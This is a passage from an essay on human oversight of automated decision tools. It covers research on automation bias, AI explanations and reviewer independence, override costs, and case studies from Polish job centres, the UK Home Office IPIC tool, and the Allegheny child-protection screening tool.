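Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result for explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten. Each group of 20 saw the AI's answers in a different form.

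| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5 per cent | 27.5 per cent | 48.5 per cent |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 72.5 per cent |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3 per cent | 36.2 per cent | 55.5 per cent |
| Probability of each option | 55.0 per cent | 35.0 per cent | 47.0 per cent |

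Generated explanations raised both *A* and *R*, as the argument for them predicts. People who read them were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60 per cent, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Among 100 people in five groups, those who read generated explanations corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent, though the differences among the groups could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent. The explanation then raised their confidence but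 not their accuracy.

### How easily a reason can be checked

These results make sense if an explanation helps mainly when checking it is easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five earlier experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a reader can compare each step with the text. Checking a verbal description of a visual pattern takes nearly as much work as finding the pattern.

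Some explanations give a reviewer no way to check whether the AI's prediction is right. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people use a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. An explanation might be that the student studies five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class, but both facts can be true of a student who fails the course. Explanations made participants agree with the AI more often, and the extra agreement was largely with wrong predictions.

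Contrary to what the researchers expected, neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in agreement. Extremely persuasive ones raised it less and slowed people down. A lender therefore can't assume that a sober tone will remove an explanation's influence.

In the loan case, an officer can check the paragraph's claim of "two missed payments" against the file in a minute, but nobody can look up whether the applicant would have defaulted. An explanation may therefore help officers catch a mixed-up credit record and still make them too confident in a wrong estimate. Clinicians face a similar difficulty. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

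Ease of checking is the best available account of the differences, but it rests mostly on comparisons between experiments that also differed in their participants, models and incentives. A lender could test it by planting easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify errors in otherwise similar loan files.

### Admitting doubt and holding a view

Reviewers also need to recognise when a file supports no decision yet. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36 per cent of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6 per cent when they could consult it.

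In the second experiment, people who were not paid for accuracy gave correct answers 10 per cent of the time with access to the AI and 28 per cent without it. Their average confidence was 76 with access and 30 without. Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In the third experiment, some people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They declined 41 per cent of questions without the AI and 8 per cent with it. The effect persisted when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

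This is evidence about people's tendency to accept an available answer, whether or not it comes with reasons. The participants also had no file to check. Still, a lender that adds an "ask the applicant for more information" button shouldn't expect officers to use it much once a recommendation is on the screen.

An AI can sway people more when it gives reasons for its answers. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put moral dilemmas to 165 people. One group heard six actors, posing as fellow participants on a video call, unanimously give answers that most people would reject. Two other groups heard a synthetic voice, presented as an AI, give the same answers, one with a sentence or two of justification and the other without. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and clearly more than the AI that gave none.

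People seem to have yielded to the actors and the AI in different ways. In the group with the actors, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from what people wrote on their private forms, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group with the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, whereas the actors mostly secured public agreement. The groups had only about 40 people each, and a dilemma has no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence, not error. Reasons also appeal to people independently of the advice they accompany. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose an AI adviser, and the most popular one appealed to their values while recommending the opposite of what those values favoured.

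### When the AI writes the checker's brief

When an AI system recommends a refusal and also explains it, the reviewer gets information about the case from the system they have to check. The system determines which facts the reviewer reads first, which documents look relevant and what is left out. In the loan case, the system never retrieved the applicant's letter, so even a careful reading of its explanation would not have revealed the letter.

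A more faithful explanation would not solve this problem, because the paragraph already described the recommendation accurately. The credit file contained the missed payments, and they raised the estimate, but the debts were another person's.

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both read the same explanation. Suppose two physicians would each have answered correctly alone, and they respond to CORA at the rates in Chanda and colleagues' study without consulting each other. Both would accept a wrong answer in about 43 per cent of cases if both found support for it, and in fewer than 1 per cent if neither did.

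Duties stay separate only if the checker has a source of information that the AI did not select. Three remedies are meant to provide one: having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's output, fetching the evidence separately, and presenting the case against the recommendation.

### Judging first

A reviewer who records a view before seeing the AI's recommendation can't use that recommendation as a starting point. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions, measures of this kind have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three measures meant to make them think harder failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect.

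People who judge first can still be swayed. All of Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered alone before they saw CORA's advice, and most still gave up a correct answer when a wrong one seemed well supported. People who are confident in their first judgement are less likely to abandon it. In Cohen and colleagues' staged puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. Confident people may also resist good advice.

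The best trial of the order of work found no gain in accuracy from having people form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own on difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and the others 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's opinion. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by about nine points.

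However, the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so a physician usually gained by agreeing with it. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong, which is when independent judgement should matter most.

Cases took 631 seconds on average when the AI went first and 688 when the physician did. That difference could also be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. If having the reviewer judge first added a minute to each loan file, a lender with 1,000 decisions a day would need nearly 17 more hours of work each day. This order might also earn the lender some goodwill. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about medical consultations were averse to AI help with diagnosis, but not when the physician had judged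 first.

The reviewer's first view also has to stay hidden from the AI. Everett and colleagues had told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, yet its analysis tended to repeat what the physician had written. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) then measured this effect in 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When the models saw an expert's reasoning, the share of runs in which they listed at least three of the expert's suspected diagnoses rose from 66 to 94 per cent.

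The models listed the right diagnosis less often when the reasoning they were given left it out. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points, but it was nearly 30 points for GPT-4o and negligible for some newer models. A loan officer who types "probably refuse" and then asks for a second opinion in the same window may therefore get only a better-written version of their own view. Loan software can avoid this by storing the officer's view where the AI can't read it until it has finished its own analysis.

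### Fetching the evidence separately

Another remedy is to show the reviewer the source documents before the AI's summary of them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading order on 278 people, who rated products such as a camera and a dog leash using customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. Sometimes the two conflicted. The summary influenced people who read it before the reviews more than those who read it afterwards, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them, so asking officers whether the AI influences them is unlikely to show whether it does.

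Shopping for a friend is very different from lending, but the change is easy to try. The software could open the applicant's documents automatically and display the paragraph only afterwards. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that people will look at evidence if it is one click away. A separate search, preferably one that lists everything in the file, should choose the documents. If the software opens only what the AI cited, it will not open the letter.

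Instead of having an officer read a whole file, a lender might ask them a few specific questions, such as "Has the applicant disputed anything in the credit record?" *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for this. On 122 questions about which the AI was unsure, showing people its two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could be due to chance. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers showed no such imbalance. Such questions would take less time than a full independent decision and would direct the officer to where the AI is known to be weak.

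### Showing the case against

A reviewer can also look for reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which requiring people to do this significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People also found the most effective measures the most frustrating and cumbersome. Staff who have to write down such reasons on every file may soon start pasting in the same sentence.

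Having the AI write the objections would be easier for staff, but the evidence for it is weaker. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, one group read explanations that pointed out where the evidence conflicted with the AI's verdict. They followed the AI's wrong verdicts 32 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people given no explanations, but the difference was not reliable. Some found the explanations contradictory and confusing.

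If the same AI writes both cases, it will leave the same documents out of each. In the loan example, it might object that eight months in a job is not very short, and never mention the letter. A different system with access to the scanned folder would be more likely to mention it. Staff would need perhaps 40 seconds to read 150 words of objections, and they would learn to skip them if most were trivial. The lender could limit objections to refusals close to the ceiling or to files that contain a letter from the applicant.

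The lender could apply these measures to only one of the two people on a file, since it can be enough for one of them to judge independently, as the earlier example of 1,000 mistakes showed. The officer could use the AI's paragraph to prepare the decision, while the releasing colleague reads the documents and records a view before opening either the paragraph or the officer's reasons. The lender would then have to pay for the extra minutes of only one person per file.

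## Authority: who decides when a person may overrule the system

Under the lender's rules, a releasing colleague who has read the applicant's letter and thinks the AI is wrong may overrule it. But an override takes time, may need an explanation, and puts the colleague's name on a loan that could go bad.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied this gap between rules and practice in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some would do serious damage, so neither wants to pick at random. Either can spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. The boss chooses if informed, but otherwise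 does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could have refused.

The boss has less reason to look into the projects as the subordinate gets better. Let *B* be the value to the boss of the best project, *e* the probability that the subordinate finds out which projects are good, and *α* the probability that the subordinate's favourite is also best for the boss. An uninformed boss can expect *αeB* from relying on the subordinate, so finding out adds

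$$(1-\alpha e)B$$

Finding out is worth 40 per cent of *B* if *αe* is 0.6, but only 5 per cent if it is 0.95. A loan officer working with an accurate AI system is in much the same position as the second boss. The officer may stop opening files, without being lazy or biased, because a file seldom changes the answer.

Aghion and Tirole thought that giving subordinates real authority could be good policy, because subordinates have more reason to look for good proposals when they expect them to be accepted. This benefit does not apply to a credit model, which runs the same analysis whether or not people trust it.

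### What it costs to disagree

Aghion and Tirole's boss can refuse a proposal at no cost. A reviewer in an office usually can't, and a small model shows how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer believes that a recommendation is wrong with probability *q*. Accepting a wrong recommendation brings blame *a*, and overriding a correct one brings blame *r*. Overriding also takes effort *k*, such as writing an explanation or finding a supervisor, whether or not the reviewer is right. The expected cost of accepting is *qa*, and the expected cost of overriding is (1 − *q*)*r* + *k*. A reviewer who cares only about these costs will override if

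$$q > \frac{r+k}{a+r}$$

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Blame for a wrong acceptance (*a*) | Blame for a wrong override (*r*) | Effort of overriding (*k*) | How sure the reviewer must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 60 per cent |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 71 per cent |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 86 per cent |

In the last row, a reviewer who is 80 per cent sure that the recommendation is wrong still signs it. If the effort of overriding is as large as the blame for a wrong acceptance, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and the reviewer signs the recommendation even when certain that it is wrong.

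Overriding a good recommendation can be worse for a reviewer (*r*) than accepting a bad one (*a*). A reviewer who accepts a bad recommendation can point to the system, and often nobody notices the mistake, whereas one who overrides a good recommendation has acted alone. The EDPS wrote that staff fear overruling a recommendation that later proves correct. Some employers raise *r* further, as insurers do when they set targets for how closely staff follow a prediction. But a reviewer who minds harming an applicant has a larger *a* than the office rules alone would produce.

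The same costs affect whether the reviewer discovers errors. Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and reading the whole file, at a cost *c*, reveals which. Reading saves the reviewer *a* − *k* each time it exposes a wrong recommendation, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 0.05(*a* − *k*). That limit is 0.5 in the first row of the table and 0.1 in the last. A reviewer in the last row will therefore put in only a fifth as much effort, and will seldom reach 86 per cent certainty. The experiments on persuasive explanations suggest that they can lower *q* further.

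### Job centres in Poland

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a system that fits the last row fairly well. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes how it sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. It used 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest from an interview at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work.

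Two thirds of people went into the middle group, which received most of the resources. About 30 per cent went into the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and local offices had little to offer them. Someone given the wrong profile could therefore miss out on a training course or a subsidised job.

Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's choice, but early statistics indicate that they overrode it in just under one case in 100. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In the model's terms, *k* and *r* were both high. The blame for a wrong acceptance was probably low, because the law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the system had profiled them or to demand that a person reconsider. Many still complained through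 the administrative courts or authorities.

Clerks who criticised the system were still reluctant to override it. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that policy and local organisation both contributed to this reluctance. It also found that some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it.

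This makes the figure of one in 100 hard to interpret. A clerk who wants a different profile can refuse the computer's choice, or can pick a different option from the list of 22 so that the computer chooses the preferred profile. AlgorithmWatch mentions cases in which the outcome was adjusted to suit the unemployed person. If clerks did this by changing answers, they had real authority that does not appear in the override statistics. The record would then contain an answer that the person never gave and an agreement between clerk and computer that never happened, and a ministry reading it would conclude that the system worked well.

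*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research on over-reliance concentrated on the limits of human attention and neglected the setting. The paper groups the influences on Polish clerks into policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. Variation between offices supports this emphasis on setting. All the offices used the same software, but in many the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its answer was one part of a longer assessment.

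The system ended for reasons that had little to do with overrides. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third group. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then proposed a law to abolish it by December 2019.

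### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The dispute in British immigration enforcement is about the software, whereas in Poland the fear of blame came from supervisors. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to people's records and recommends what immigration staff should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom-of-information requests before it received heavily redacted copies of the training materials.

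Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) reports, based on these documents, that a caseworker must accept or reject each recommendation, and under some of the rules can also put it on hold. A caseworker can accept a recommendation without a written explanation, but to reject one they must write an explanation and make sure that the tool does not pick up the same case again for the same purpose. Both requirements add to *k*.

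*Automating the hostile environment*, an earlier Privacy International analysis, adds that staff have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, and treats this as further pressure to accept. This is weaker evidence, because a caseworker might find it easier to reject a recommendation knowing that there is time to reverse the decision.

The Home Office disagrees with this account. Its position appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on one of the information requests. The Home Office said that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant an application or bail. Staff may reject recommendations, the department encourages them to do so where an action is inappropriate, and there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because someone still has to enter the action in the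 main casework system. The department also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year.

The ICO accepted this explanation. But the case was about whether the Home Office could black out parts of its documents, and the ICO did not examine how caseworkers behave. Privacy International concedes that the department's denial may be strictly true, but argues that a recommendation to pursue someone leads towards a decision about that person. It cites a contract for the tool that defines an "intervention" as tasks that help to remove someone from the UK.

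Much of the Home Office's answer concerns *r*. If there are no targets and managers really do welcome rejections, a caseworker has little to fear from wrongly rejecting a recommendation. But these conditions don't change *k*, the effort involved, which is still higher for rejecting than for accepting. How much the extra effort matters depends on the caseload. A caseworker with ten recommendations a day can easily explain a few rejections, while one with 100 may start to avoid them. Settling the matter would require measuring how often caseworkers reject recommendations and how often they are right to do so.

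Organisations have good reason to ask for explanations of rejections, which are usually rarer than acceptances and show the people who maintain the rules where the rules go wrong. But requiring explanations only for rejections makes the record lopsided. According to Privacy International's reading of the department's impact assessment, the tool keeps each recommendation for at least five years and deletes the other personal data it used. An auditor would find a reason for a rejection in the tool, but only a date and a status for an acceptance, and would have to search other systems for any sign that the caseworker had thought about the accepted case.

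Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which decisions involved a recommendation. The Home Office also had a tool for reviewing whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. In September 2024, the department told Privacy International that it had dropped this tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it improved efficiency. Yet Privacy International has a Home Office letter from May 2024 that refers to a recommendation by an automated support tool in one person's case.

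Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025, claiming that limited human involvement and "design nudges" had made some decisions fully automated in practice. The group asked for an order to stop the Home Office using the tools to process personal data, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Despite its headline, the article shows only that the ICO had received a complaint. Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, written in early 2026, says the group had heard of no decision, and no outcome appears to have become public since. Open Rights Group's *New report* listed IPIC among the tools in use in October 2026.

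### Two reviewers with the same override rate

An override rate is hard to interpret unless someone also knows when the system was wrong. The Polish rate of one in 100 looks too low, but a regulator would need that information before demanding a higher one. In an invented example, two reviewers each handle 1,000 files, the system is wrong on 80 of them, and each reviewer overrides 50 recommendations, or 5 per cent. That rate doesn't show how many of the 80 errors either reviewer caught.

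| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 45 | 5 |
| Overrides that create an error | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 40 | 120 |

Reviewer A halves the number of wrong decisions, and reviewer B increases it by half. A manager who looks only at the override rate can't tell them apart, and demanding more overrides may produce more like reviewer B's. An override rate close to zero could mean that the system is nearly perfect, that reviewers never look, or that clerks change the inputs instead.

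To tell these apart, a researcher needs cases in which the system's answer was wrong for a known reason while staff worked as normal. It would be unethical to cause such errors deliberately on a child-protection hotline, but they happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

### The Allegheny hotline

The county's hotline receives calls from people who suspect that a child is being neglected or abused. The law requires an investigation of some calls, such as those alleging abuse. For most of the others, a call screener decides whether to send someone to investigate. Screeners know what the caller told them and can look up the family in county databases, which hold hundreds of items on earlier child-welfare contacts, criminal records, public benefits and mental health treatment.

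Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed these records into a score from 1 to 20. It uses two statistical models, one to predict whether the authorities will place the child outside the home and the other to predict whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees only the highest score that either model gives to any child in the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that staff had three hours of training before the launch, and that a call takes 25 to 35 minutes, including the written report.

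The county made investigation the default when a child's placement score was 18 or more. The screen labelled such a call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener could not close it without a supervisor's approval. This separated duties in only one direction, since one person could open an investigation against a low score but it took two to decline one against a high score. The rule can be defended if missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. However, the system's own score determines when a second person is involved, much as the AI's score determined how many radiologists read a scan in the Swedish trial.

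The label was less binding than it sounds, because screeners and supervisors together went against the default in more than a third of cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which screeners had a choice. Staff investigated 66 per cent of the calls that carried the label. Another figure quoted for the tool, a concurrence rate of 61 per cent, is similar.

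The tool did influence staff, though. The researchers computed scores for calls from before the launch and found that staff had investigated 58 per cent of those that would have reached the threshold. After the launch the figure was 71 per cent, and the rise came in the month of the launch. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, because the county investigates as many as its resources allow, so the tool mainly changed which families received a visit.

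### The wrong scores

A software fault made some of the scores wrong. When the tool looked up a family's history during a call, certain database queries returned zero instead of a count or a "yes", so a family with several earlier reports might appear to have none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but the wrong ones tended to be too low. Cheng and Chouldechova write that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it.

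The county kept the score that each screener had seen, along with the screener's decision. After the fault was discovered, the correct scores could be calculated from each family's records, and researchers could compare them with the scores the screeners had seen. They needed the stored scores because nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions followed the correct score, which they had never seen, more closely than the score on their screens. The evidence is clearest for calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Staff investigated almost 60 per cent of these calls when the displayed score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent when it was correct or too high.

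Calls that should have been labelled "mandatory" but were scored too low are a harder test. Because of the fault, these calls were no longer investigated by default, and a screener could have closed them without a supervisor. Staff investigated them at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high, though less clearly. They investigated 57 per cent of the calls labelled by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all labelled calls and 45 per cent of calls in general. The higher rate than for calls in general does not prove that the label misled anyone, because some of these families may have been just below the threshold and worth a visit anyway. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no marked difference between scores that were too high and scores that were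 correct.

The model of blame is one possible explanation for this imbalance. Suppose that missing a child in danger brings blame of 10 and an unnecessary investigation brings blame of 4. A screener who sees a low score should investigate once there is a 29 per cent chance that the score is wrong. If the effort of asking a supervisor counts as 2, the same screener has to be 86 per cent sure that a high score is wrong before closing the case. A simpler explanation is that missing reports are easy to spot for someone who opens the family's history, while the errors that inflated scores may have been less visible.

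Asking a supervisor for approval takes effort, which can discourage overrides, but a supervisor who agrees to close a case also takes on part of the blame. If this lowers the screener's share from 10 to 2, the threshold falls from 86 to 67 per cent, below the 71 per cent that would apply if the screener could close the case alone. An approval step can therefore encourage overrides, provided that supervisors actually share the blame.

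The correct score is only what the tool would have predicted from accurate data, and it may still be wrong about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at the outcomes of investigators' visits. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that screeners had picked out families who needed help, though the county's decision to open a case is also a judgement.

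Clerks in the Polish offices had a similar right to disagree but almost never used it. The Allegheny screeners had heard the caller, could look up the correct history and had about half an hour for each call. Those who had worked there before 2016 had also learned to decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool gave no explanation. If it had listed the facts behind each score, staff might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the database.

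The fault went on for two and a half years, even though screeners made up for it call by call. If they had noted why they disagreed with the score, and someone had read the notes in bulk, repeated comments such as "score seems to miss earlier reports" might have exposed the fault much sooner.

### Senior and junior screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the launch, who had never worked without a score, would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using calls from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool was introduced, and as junior if they had started afterwards and handled at least 300.

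Senior screeners investigated more often than junior and temporary staff who saw the same displayed score in similar circumstances. Junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. There was no evidence that experience affected how well screeners made up for the fault. That is somewhat reassuring about the newer staff, but the analysis may have missed an effect because both scores were available for only 20 months of calls.

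Cheng and Chouldechova conclude that agencies with high staff turnover should look for ways to preserve what experienced workers know. Junior screeners in their study worked beside colleagues who remembered how to decide without the tool, and may have learned from them. Results might differ in an office where nobody has that experience.

### Race, poverty and the score

Black families and poor families have more contact with child-protection agencies in the United States, so a tool that learns from the agencies' records could widen that gap. The tool could also do harm if staff override it more readily for some groups than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

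They did not find this in Allegheny. After the launch, the share of calls that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls whose correct score should have triggered the default, investigations increased for both groups, slightly more for white children. The investigation rate for these calls did not vary with poverty in the family's neighbourhood.

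Cheng and Chouldechova found gaps between Black and white children at most values of the displayed score. They attribute these gaps to other characteristics of the calls and to the fault, which did not affect both groups equally. An error in a database query can therefore look like staff prejudice in the statistics, and a researcher without the correct scores could not have known.

Neither result addresses the more basic criticism that the score itself may be biased. The tool draws on records of public benefits and publicly funded services, so a family that pays for private therapy leaves fewer records than one that uses a county clinic. The tool also predicts reports and removals, which depend on the decisions of neighbours, teachers and officials. If they are quicker to report or remove a Black child than another child in the same circumstances, the model will learn to give the Black child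 a higher score. Staff could then treat everyone with the same score alike and still pass the bias on. Adjusting for the type of allegation or for who made the report has a similar weakness, because it explains a gap without showing that the gap is justified.

### Scores that changed almost nothing

A tool can also have little effect on decisions. In Douglas County, Colorado, transcripts covering 207 child-protection referrals showed only two decisions that a high score changed. An override rate could easily have hidden this. If staff would have investigated most of the high-scoring families anyway, they would appear to agree with the tool most of the time even while ignoring it.

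Transcripts are also limited because they record only the reasons people give aloud. Someone made uneasy by a score may argue from the family's history instead. In the shopping experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, people underestimated how much an AI summary had swayed them. The count of two in Douglas County is therefore better read as a low estimate than as an exact figure. It also can't be compared directly with Allegheny's rise from 58 to 71 per cent, which covers only high-scoring calls and measures change between whole periods rather than in single decisions.

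The two counties suggest that it matters a great deal whether an organisation attaches a rule to a score. In Allegheny, a high score triggered a rule, and staff who wanted to override it had to go to a supervisor. Without such a rule, the score is one more fact about a family staff already know a lot about, and they can ignore it without explaining why. This freedom protects families from faulty scores but also lets accurate ones go unused.

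### Deferring, ignoring and keeping records

Staff opinion of a tool poorly predicts how they will use it, as the Polish clerks showed. People are more likely to defer to a system when they have little time and little other information, and when an override draws more attention than an acceptance. They are more likely to ignore it when they have a fuller account of the case from another source and face no consequences for setting the score aside. Allegheny's screeners had the fuller account, but a rule also required them to take high scores seriously, and their behaviour fell between deferring to the scores and ignoring them.

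Record-keeping contributes to deference when staff must explain only their rejections of the system's recommendations. Suppose a caseworker handles 60 recommendations a day and an explanation takes three minutes. Rejecting ten adds half an hour of writing, while accepting all 60 adds none. Requiring an explanation for every answer would remove the imbalance, but the writing would take three hours a day and soon consist of stock phrases. A quicker method is to let staff give either answer with one click, then ask for a full explanation of a random tenth of both acceptances and rejections. That takes about 18 minutes a day, and disagreeing takes no longer than agreeing. The organisation would lose some explanations of rejections, which are the ones it learns most from, but it could recover a few by letting staff add optional comments.

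Who sees the record also matters. If a line manager receives a weekly list of overrides with names, *r* goes up even if nobody mentions the list. A list of acceptances that later proved wrong would raise *a*, but few organisations can produce one, because a wrong acceptance looks like any other until someone checks it. Auditors could help identify these errors by sampling accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones.

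A record that stores the score and the decision, but not how the score affected the decision, can make it easier for staff to ignore the system. The county can still report that its staff "use" the tool because it appears in every file. The Douglas County transcripts provided the missing information but required considerable resources. Recording the screener's view before the score appears, as in the example record of the refused loan, would provide some of that information and take a few seconds per call.

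## Accountability: who answers for a decision made by several hands

Suppose the applicant in the loan case learns that the missed payments belonged to someone else and asks the lender who is to blame. The officer signed the refusal and a colleague released it. But the credit bureau supplied the wrong data, the AI system never retrieved the letter, and a manager allowed only four minutes per file.

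### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain their conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge the actor and impose consequences. The forum might be a manager, an auditor, a court or a professional body.

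Any of these elements can be missing. Internal audit may read the whole record of the refusal without speaking to the officer. A complaints desk can ask questions but may only be able to apologise. An officer may also answer to several forums that check different things. The manager asks how many files the officer cleared, and if no one asks about anything else, the officer learns to work fast. The auditor asks whether the officer followed policy, and a court would ask whether the lender treated the applicant lawfully.

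Bovens distinguishes four ways of deciding who answers when an organisation has done wrong. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top responsible for everything, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. Treating the lender as a single actor helps the applicant most, because nobody has to work out who did what before the lender corrects the decision or pays compensation. Judging individuals is fairer to staff, but it requires a record as detailed as the one in the loan case.

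### Many hands and the nearest one

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the underlying difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson proposed holding individuals responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and they did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. He rejected simply blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or the whole group, because then nobody in particular has to answer.

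In the loan case, the bureau, the provider, the officer and the colleague could each have prevented the refusal. Each can truthfully say that the refusal also required someone else's mistake, but that excuses none of them, because a larger contribution by one does not make the others' contributions smaller.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish drew on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. A few case histories can show that this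 happens, but not how often.

The person closest to a failure may also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US transport safety board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that the company had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

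### What a signature proves

Many organisations hold the named person who signed a decision accountable for it. This gives the applicant someone to write to, gives the signing officer a reason to read the file, and stops staff from simply blaming the software.

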